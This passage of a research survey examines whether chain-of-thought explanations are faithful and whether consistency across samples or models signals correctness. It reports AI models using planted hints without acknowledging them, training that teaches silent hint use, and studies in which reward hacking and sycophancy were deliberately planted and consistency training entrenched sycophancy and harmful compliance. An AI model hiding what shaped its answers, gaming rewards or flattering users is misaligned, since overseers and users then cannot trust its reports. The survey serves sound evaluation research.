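| Correlation | 0.66 | 0 |

Model B mentions more of the hints that mattered, but it mentions the others just as often, so its explanations don't help a reader tell which ones mattered.

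Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, generally do better than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned hints significantly more often, even after accounting for mentions of hints that had no effect. They were still far from reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues.

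*Lie to Me* reports higher rates for newer models, but the results depend heavily on whether the tester reads the chain of thought or the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the shares were 97.8% and 5.3%. A user who sees only the final answer would rarely learn that the hint influenced the answer.

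The measured rate also depends on how mentions are detected. In the same study, a Claude Sonnet judge classified 69.7% of the explanations as acknowledging the hint, compared with 82.6% for a combination of text-matching rules and a locally run model. For hints that appealed to sycophancy, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points, which could easily change a conclusion about which hints models tend not to mention.

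A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's recommendation, the probability for Gemma 3 4B approached 0.9 with 16 samples. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra samples made little difference.

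This suggests that Gemma can sometimes report the professor's influence, but the figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. If each chain had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of 13% would be enough:

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A user normally sees one chain, and at that rate it would leave out the hint about seven times in eight.

Training can also teach a model to use hints without reporting them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model became much more likely to follow wrong hints but still rarely mentioned them. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so it didn't encourage the model to report using the hints.

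Planted hints have limits as a general test of explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank question whether models always recognise the hints, since a model can't be expected to report an influence it doesn't detect. Mayne and colleagues add that stronger models are less likely to follow hints, which leaves fewer cases to score. A method can also work well on questions with hints but poorly on other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which one training method improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

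### Checking the measures against known causes

To test whether a measure detects faithfulness, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create them by changing which claims a model relies on, mostly by putting a false claim in its prompt. One version of a model might rely on the claim that Rihanna is a researcher, and another on the claim that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

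A good measure should score a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava calculated how often seven measures did so on four tasks with two small models, where guessing would be right half the time. No measure was significantly better than guessing in all eight cases. The most reliable one tests whether the answer stays the same when the beginning of a chain of thought is reworded. It was significantly better than guessing in five cases, but it was right only 51% to 61% of the time.

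CC-SHAP's accuracy ranged from 32% to 94%. Both extremes came from a task about capital cities, where the researchers' check suggested that the models had not adopted many of the false facts. If a model still relied on the true fact, the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" could be reversed, so these results are weak evidence of how well CC-SHAP works. On the fact-checking task, where the changes worked best, its accuracy was 54% to 60%.

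Some measures scored close to zero, which seems much worse than guessing. This is probably because they give only a few possible scores, so the two explanations often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. One measure on the fact-checking task rose from 0.8% to 82.4% when the researchers replaced its pass-or-fail verdict with a continuous score. The simulatability measure in this study also scored near zero, but its predictor had to guess the original answer rather than the answer to a changed question, so the result isn't evidence against the score that Mayne and colleagues use.

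*SIFT* (2026) describes two ways to approximate the truth about faithfulness: planting a decisive hint and having experts review the explanations. But experts can't see the model's process either, and they may prefer explanations that sound reasonable. Errors can also arise when the labels are recorded. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that the documentation of one human-labelled benchmark didn't match its data on what the four categories meant.

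Newer detectors use information from inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) reports average scores of 0.749 and 0.737 on two models. The best earlier methods scored 0.655 and 0.644, and guessing would score 0.5. This is a clear improvement, but a detector trained and tested on imperfect labels can also learn the labellers' mistakes.

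Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for the causes of mistakes that models make without any planted hint. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code that picks a random number, and it misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Renaming the parameters didn't change what the code did, so the original names must have caused most of the errors.

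The repeated runs make it very unlikely that the result is due to chance, and the test doesn't rely on people's opinions about which reasons sound right. An explanation from Gemma that gave the parameter names as the cause would therefore have good support. But the experiment identifies only which detail of the input mattered. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat their own written explanations of such mistakes as established, because an explanation can correctly predict the effect of one change and still miss other causes.

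## What consistency says about correctness

If two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and no answer key is needed to know this. Matching answers may all be right or all be wrong, so agreement is evidence of correctness only if the model repeats its right answers more often than its wrong ones.

A contradiction limits how accurate a model can be, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong, and both may be. If a question has only one right answer, the share of right answers can't exceed the share of the most common answer. A model that answers five wordings of such a question with A, A, A, B and A is therefore right on at most 80% of them. This limit is only reliable if the comparator is sound. A comparator that treats "1943" and "the year 1943" as different answers will set the limit too low.

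### When agreement is evidence

Let $\pi$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Let $a$ be the share of its right answers that it repeats in every sample, and $b$ the share of its wrong answers that it repeats in every sample. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a repeated answer is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the result is $\pi$, so agreement provides no information about correctness. If $b$ is larger, agreement makes an error more likely.

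Suppose a model answers 100 questions about obscure dates and 100 about common misconceptions, sampling five answers to each. Its first answer is right on 70 questions in each set. When it gets a date wrong, its five answers usually all differ. When its first answer is a misconception, the other four repeat it.

| | Obscure dates | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers repeated in every sample | 45 of 70 | 20 of 70 |
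| Wrong answers repeated in every sample | 5 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Questions with five matching answers | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that a repeated answer is right | 90% | 40% |

Both sets have the same accuracy and the same rate of agreement, but a unanimous answer is much more likely to be right in the first set. On the misconceptions, accepting only unanimous answers would give lower accuracy than accepting every first answer.

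Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found a similar contrast in real data. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions and varied the prompts, for example by changing the order of the options. Accuracy was similar on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, but most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same while many answers on Med-HALT changed. One Med-HALT question was about a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B gave different answers depending on the order of the options, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Both models were wrong, but a consistency check would have flagged only Llama3-8B.

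### Using disagreement to find errors

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) developed *SelfCheckGPT*, an early error detector based on agreement between a model's outputs. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then sampled 20 more versions of each. A judge model checked whether each new version supported each of the 1,908 sentences in the original passages. The fewer versions supported a sentence, the higher its estimated chance of being false.

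Annotators found at least a minor inaccuracy in 73% of the sentences. The detector scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding these sentences, where guessing would score 73. GPT-3's token probabilities, which also indicate uncertainty, scored at most 87.5. Checking the sentences against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article scored 93.6, hardly better than checking them against GPT-3's own samples. The real article had a clearer advantage on the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely made up. On that task, it scored 65.3, compared with 53.2 for the samples and 29.7 for guessing. The test suited the method because invented biographical details tend to differ between samples.

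Semantic entropy applies the same idea to the meanings of sampled answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024 to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

Rabinovich and colleagues wrote 3 to 10 rewordings for each type of question in a set of 14,267 factual questions and tested five language models. They then trained a statistical model to predict whether an answer would be right from the consistency of answers across the wordings, the similarity of ten sampled answers, the question's category, and how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They report that its predictions were significantly better than the baselines.

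Consistency and accuracy mostly rose together across categories, but answers to questions about religion were highly consistent and often wrong. There are few well-known religions to choose from, so the wrong answers were probably often the same. The three models with one kind of architecture also broke the pattern, since they were more consistent on average than the other two but less accurate. Consistency was therefore more useful for predicting which questions a model would get right than for choosing between models.

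### Errors that repeat

Researchers usually score error detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses AUROC to compare how well detectors catch errors that repeat and errors that scatter. It counts an error as repeated if a model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning. The table shows the range of scores across four models and two sets of questions.

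| Detector | Scattered errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.69–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from its definition, because it detects errors through disagreement between samples and can't flag a wrong answer that every sample repeats. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. They also did worse on repeated errors, so a model that repeats a wrong answer tends to look confident by other measures too.

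Tan and colleagues also tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so a larger share of their remaining errors were ones that resampling can't detect. A larger model's repeated answers are still more reliable overall if it repeats more right answers and the same number of wrong ones.

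Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common detectors identify consistency, not correctness. They tested four detectors on three sets of questions, for 12 combinations in total. The average detection score differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. The conclusion is a little too strong, since the difference between right and wrong answers was still significant in half of the combinations. It fits TruthfulQA well, though, where that difference was never significant and most of the errors repeated.

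The benefit of agreement also varies among more capable models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The table shows how often the majority answer was right on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Right on all questions | Right on questions with at least 80% agreement |
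|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but its consistent answers were only 4 percentage points more likely to be correct than its answers overall. For GPT-4.1 mini with a chain of thought, the difference was 14 points. Some answer keys may be wrong, which would make consistency look like a weaker sign of correctness than it is.

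For every model, agreement predicted correctness better on competition mathematics than on GPQA. This is expected from the formula, because wrong answers can be spread over more values in mathematics. A mathematics answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while a GPQA question has only three wrong options.

Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models have since replaced both, so these rates may not apply to current models.

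### Whether hallucinations are a form of variance

In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick offer a more optimistic account of what stability can achieve. They start from a standard formula in statistics:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far a model's average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much its predictions vary around that average. Flouro and Chadwick use "hallucination" only for errors due to variance, meaning wrong answers that change when someone rewords the question. They classify a wrong answer that stays the same as bias or missing knowledge.

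The title is therefore true by definition. Making a model more stable will reduce hallucinations in this sense, but not the falsehoods the model repeats consistently. Most researchers use "hallucination" for any false output, and in that sense the claim doesn't hold.

The formula also applies to numerical predictions with squared errors, where reducing variance always helps if the bias stays the same. Reducing variance doesn't always help when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right capital of a country in 40% of its samples and the same wrong city in the other 60%. If it always gave its most common answer, its accuracy on that question would fall from 40% to 0.

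Flouro and Chadwick recognise this danger and recommend always reporting accuracy alongside stability, but their main tables omit accuracy. Their evidence comes from one small model (0.6 billion parameters). Removing about a third of its parameters raised its stability from 23.8% to 55.9% in one test, but lowered it from 44.0% to 23.2% on 50 factual questions. They attribute the second result to the model settling on answers that were "stable but wrong", which is hard to reconcile with the fall in stability.

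### Why more samples aren't more witnesses

Imagine five independent witnesses who are each right 60% of the time about yes-or-no questions. If all five say "yes", and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the chance that they are right is:

$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.4^5} \approx 0.88$$

With 20 such witnesses, it would be more than 99.9%. Twenty samples from one model don't provide the same assurance, because they all depend on the same parameters and training, and a misconception learned in training can affect every sample. More samples give a better estimate of which answer the model favours, but they can't establish that this answer is right. In the example about obscure dates, if the model kept giving the same 50 unanimous answers through a thousand more samples, the chance that one picked at random was right would still be 90%.

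The wording or layout of a prompt can also influence every sample drawn from it. Ding reordered the options on 48 GPQA questions and took 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content under every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. So some of the samples' original agreement was on a position in the list. Changing the wording or the order can reveal these influences, but it can't remove what the model learned in training.

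### Comparing different models

A second model is a better witness if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to calculate how often two models are wrong together:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and only the first term remains. The next table applies the formula to two hypothetical models that each get 20% of four-option questions wrong.

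| | Unrelated errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both models wrong | 4.0% | 8.8% |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 98% | 93% |

Even with correlated errors, the second model is useful. When both models give the same answer, it is right 93% of the time, compared with 80% for a single model's answer. But these shared answers are wrong more than three times as often as they would be if the models' errors were independent.

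The 60% in the table comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, since good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so random choice is a low baseline.

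Ding used a stricter standard that allows for each model's preferred letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong (71%), compared with an expected rate of 38%. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. For Claude Opus 4.7, the count was 6 of 12, which could be due to chance.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. The findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the much larger Llama model probably answered many of Qwen's questions correctly. Tan and colleagues also used questions without a short list of options and required every sample to agree.

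Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a vote across models can outperform a model trained to grade each step of a solution, but identifies low correlation between errors as the decisive condition.

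For numerical estimates, correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. Averaging $n$ equally good estimates whose errors have a correlation of $r$ reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event will make nearly every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

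Choosing a second model from a different family seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on whether claims were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had an average error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within families. But the share of false claims that both models judged true was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and it was slightly higher with another way of reading the verdicts. In the example with 20% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce joint errors from 8.8% to 7.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.3 and lowering both error rates to 15% would reduce them to 6.1%. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different family.

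Disagreement between models is a good reason to check their outputs more closely. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test in which a second model, tried only to save money, disagreed with the first on one item. This revealed a wrong translation that had been missed. The disagreement did not by itself prove an error, since two different outputs can both be acceptable.

A second model can also help detect errors without writing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable the words of one model's answer were under a second model. On MMLU, this detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was less reliable on trivia questions, where the first model's uncertainty sometimes detected errors better. The models had at most 8 billion parameters,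 so the results may differ for larger ones.

Contradictions can prove that two models share an error. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about each claim in pairs of opposites, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error without an answer key. On three sets of questions, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, depending on the set. The contradictions alone could prove a rate of only 2% to 11%. In most of the remaining shared errors, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent.

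## When consistency is a reason for trust

People can trust a model more or less than it deserves. Researchers study people's trust by showing them a model's answers and recording how often they follow those answers. Whether the model deserves that trust depends on how it behaves, including on questions nobody has tested. Consistency matters to both, but it can lead people to trust a model more without making the model more trustworthy.

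### How people react to inconsistency

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, participants read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's replies, then answered three questions about them. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's ability lower. They also did better on the three questions, but only after a statistical adjustment for factors such as the share of correct passages. With three passages, the improvement was not significant even after the adjustment.

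Some participants who read three passages had initially given a different answer from the one in most of the passages. When all three passages agreed, 19 of 21 switched to the AI's answer, compared with 38 of 54 when one passage dissented. The drop was about the same whether the majority was right (from 92% to 71%) or wrong (from 89% to 69%). The groups are small, but the result suggests that disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI without making them better at judging when to follow it.

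In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied contradictions within a single answer. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with a prepared answer attributed to a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources were more helpful. When an answer had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%.

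Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

This may not mean that contradictions make people more careful. In all three cases, the conflicting detail pointed to the right answer, so participants could have used it without being troubled by the contradiction. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't show whether contradictions also lead people to reject right answers.

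A later experiment with 604 people filled that gap. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how videos about language models affect people's views of them, but they also gave participants answers from Theta. This time, right and wrong answers were equally likely to contain a contradiction.

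| | Consistent answers | Inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with Theta | 85% | 62% |
| Time spent on the question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Participant wrote a follow-up question | 22% | 43% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Participant answered correctly | 45% | 45% |

People were more careful with inconsistent answers, in that they spent about a third longer on them and had more questions about them, but their judgments were no more accurate. Since half of Theta's answers were right, the unchanged accuracy implies that the contradictions led people to reject right answers about as often as wrong ones.

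Whether this caution helps depends on how often inconsistent answers are right. If a contradiction lowers agreement by $d$ for right and wrong answers alike, and a share $r$ of the inconsistent answers are right, then accuracy on questions with two options changes by:

$$\Delta = d(1 - 2r)$$

Chen and colleagues found a drop of 23 points. With a drop of that size, accuracy would rise by about 14 points if 20% of the inconsistent answers were right, and fall by about 18 points if 90% were. Contradictions outside the laboratory are probably more common in wrong answers than in right ones, as they were in the answers that Kim and colleagues collected, so some caution makes sense.

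### Agreement between several advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond when several AI advisers agree or disagree. In the main part of the study, 260 people made 50 predictions about people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices. They could revise each prediction after reading advice from one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was 70% accurate, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The table shows what people did when the majority of a three-adviser panel disagreed with their first prediction.

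| Task | Switched to right advice: panel unanimous | Switched to right advice: panel split | Kept own right answer: panel unanimous | Kept own right answer: panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A unanimous panel led people to accept more right advice, but also to give up more of their own right answers. A single dissenting adviser reduced both. The advisers may have agreed on the easier cases, which could explain part of the difference. With five advisers, people's accuracy improved on every task after a four-to-one split, but on none after a three-to-two split.

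Quiz teams with two AI helpers behaved similarly in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). When the helpers disagreed, teams switched answers only 45% of the time, even if one helper was right. When one helper agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team did not take correct advice 64.5% of the time.

The advisers in these two studies were separate models. Repeated samples from one model are weaker evidence, but someone who sees five matching answers may not realise this.

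Hiding inconsistency would probably increase misplaced reliance. If a developer removed the contradictions from Theta's explanations without correcting its answers, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that people would accept more wrong answers. Showing only one of several conflicting samples has a similar effect, because the user never learns about the others. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 15 people read a single passage that contradicted their own answer, and 14 of them switched to the AI's answer.

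Showing people all the disagreement isn't clearly better, because they then reject correct answers too. Lee and colleagues used their data to simulate models of different accuracy, and found that reading three passages lowered comprehension scores at nearly every level of accuracy. They recommend showing one answer if a model is right more than 90% of the time, and two if it is less accurate.

### From tests to deserved trust

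How people react to inconsistency doesn't settle how much it should matter to them. The argument that a model must be consistent to deserve trust has three premises:

1. To rely on a model, a user needs good reason to expect acceptable answers to the questions they will ask.
2. Nobody can test all of those questions in advance, so the reason has to come from tests on other questions.
3. Tests on some questions support expectations about others only if the model's behaviour is stable between them.

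If all three are true, anyone who relies on test results needs the model to behave consistently between the test questions and their own.

The second premise is false when the user can check each answer. A mathematician with a computer-checked proof doesn't need to predict how the model that wrote it will behave next time.

The third premise needs a qualification. Suppose a hospital tests a model on a random sample of its patients' questions and finds that 90% of the answers are right. It can expect about 90% of the model's answers to similar patients' questions to be right, even if each answer depends on how the question is worded. This prediction only requires the overall rate to be stable.

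Consistency on individual questions matters when the hospital wants to know which answers it can rely on. Suppose the hospital tests two models on one wording of each of 200 common questions, then lets each model answer only the questions that model got right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of errors | Wrong under every wording of 20 questions | Wrong 10% of the time on every question, depending on the wording |
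| Questions passed | 180 | About 180 |
| Accuracy on new wordings of those questions | 100% | 90% |

Both models have the same accuracy at first, but the test identifies the questions Model A gets wrong, so the hospital can exclude them. Excluding the questions Model B failed does not improve its accuracy, because its errors depend on how a question is worded rather than which question is asked.

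Most users also can't test a model on a random sample of their own questions. The argument is sound for them because they rely on published results for questions that other people chose and worded, and they need some assurance that those results hold for other wordings.

Consistency still isn't enough to justify trust. Model A is perfectly consistent on the 20 questions it gets wrong, and without an answer key the hospital couldn't tell which ones they are. A model can also be consistently unfair and pass a rewording test, for example by ranking job applicants with foreign names lower under every wording of the instructions. Changing only the names and checking that the ranking stays the same would reveal the bias, but the tester has to think of running this second consistency test.

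Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring tools, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires them to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, which mainly means maintaining performance over time. A system could have the same accuracy every month and still change many of its answers when someone rewords the questions. A rewording test fits better under robustness, which the article connects with resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but the article sets no minimum for how often answers must agree after rewording.

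### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also use consistency as a training target. One of the objectives that Pres and colleagues propose adds it to an ordinary measure of performance:

$$\max_\theta \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(x, y)]\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measures how well the model does on individual examples. As before, $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent group of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to consistency. Another version allows only parameters that satisfy the consistency rules exactly. A third version takes the answer probabilities that satisfy the rules and are closest to the model's own, and moves the model towards them.

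The performance term is needed because a model can satisfy $\phi$ trivially. For example, one model might be right 80% of the time and inconsistent on 20% of the groups, while another replies "I can't help with that" to everything. If $\mathcal{L}$ is accuracy, the first model scores $0.8 - 0.2\lambda$ and the second scores 0. Training would favour the useful model if $\lambda$ is below 4 and the useless one if $\lambda$ is above 4. Vague answers are harder to rule out, because "It depends on your circumstances" is consistent with almost any other answer and a grader may not mark it as wrong.

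Pinneri and Louizos found a related problem when they trained guard models, which rate the safety of another model's replies from 0 to 1. Before training, one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a rating of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. To reduce such differences, Pinneri and Louizos had each guard model rate several rewordings of a reply, combined the ratings into one target, $\hat{p}$, and trained the model to bring each rating $p_i$ closer to it by minimising:

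$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

This training requires no human labels, but the choice of target matters a lot. When the target was the average rating, the share of borderline replies whose verdict changed after rewording fell from about 52% to 14% for the three larger models, but their accuracy on a test with human labels also fell by about 0.7%. The training had pushed the ratings upwards, so the models leaned towards calling everything safe. Pinneri and Louizos call this "robust in a trivial sense", and it is a dangerous bias for a safety filter.

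Their preferred target depends on how the ratings are spread. If a few rewordings get unusually high ratings, they ignore those ratings and set the target near the lower end, and they do the reverse for unusually low ratings. With this target, the share of borderline replies whose verdict changed fell only to 29%, but accuracy rose by 2.75%, so the models with the worse consistency score were the better safety filters.

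Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles they had not used in training, such as legalese and pirate talk, and concluded that the improvement carried over, but their detailed results are mixed. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the share of changed verdicts fell from 20.0% to 16.7% among replies it had first rated clearly unsafe, but rose from 18.9% to 26.9% among those it had first rated clearly safe.

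### When training reinforces a fault

Consistency training can also make an existing fault more common. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters so that each had one of four faults. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured how often the fault appeared before and after. One kind samples three answers and trains the model on the one it is most confident in. Another takes the model's answer to a neutral prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as the user's opinion.

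| Fault | Runs | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 175 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after training on narrow bad examples) | 160 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation (relying on an irrelevant feature of a text) | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

The runs add up to 682, but the paper gives a total of 602, apparently because it counts only half of the runs for two of the methods. With either total, the contrast between sycophancy and the first two faults is far too large to be due to chance.

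To create sycophantic models, Africa and Mani trained models on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. They then tested whether the models also confirmed wrong answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. The largest contrast came from a method that makes the model's internal activity similar for neutral and misleading prompts. It reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19.

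Earlier researchers had used the same method to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that those researchers started with ordinary models, which usually respond well to neutral prompts. Africa and Mani's own models were often sycophantic on neutral prompts too, so the training gave them bad examples to copy.

Choosing among a model's samples can also reinforce a fault if the selection favours it. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and the model is always more confident in those. The most confident of three samples will be sycophantic unless none of the three is, so the share of sycophantic answers in the training data will be:

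$$1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$$

Africa and Mani found that higher-scoring answers were usually about as likely to show the fault as lower-scoring ones, so this kind of selection can't explain most of their results. As a control, they trained models on the models' own answers without selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and hardly affected sycophancy, while two of the consistency methods raised sycophancy by 4.2 and 7.8 points. Much of the reduction in reward hacking may therefore come from training on self-generated text, and the increase in sycophancy may come from how the consistency methods choose or revise answers. They acknowledge that they don't have a complete explanation.

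The faults were planted deliberately, and faults that arise naturally may respond differently. The results also depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training, but didn't increase in the versions that already had it. The danger may be greatest for developers who apply consistency training before training a model on human feedback.

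### Tests to keep out of training

Once developers train a model on a consistency score, a high score becomes weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to satisfy that particular test. Other tests can show whether the improvement extends beyond it. The table gives invented results for one model before training and after two kinds of consistency training.

| | Before | After training A | After training B |
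|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording agreement | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| Rewording agreement in styles not used in training | 68% | 87% | 72% |
| Answer changes when the question's meaning is reversed | 80% | 82% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 78% | 64% |
| Refusals and vague answers | 4% | 4% | 17% |
| Agrees with a user's wrong answer | 12% | 11% | 30% |

Agreement across rewordings alone can't distinguish the two results. After training B, the model mostly handles familiar styles better, often ignores changes in meaning, avoids more questions, and agrees with more of its users' mistakes. As with tests of social pressure, a tester should also check how the model responds when users are right.

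Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterwards, especially on models of a different size. Their results show why the tests should cover more than the fault developers have in mind. The average score on a separate measure of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of fine-tuning might have had some of the same effect, but a consistency score would not have revealed the increase.

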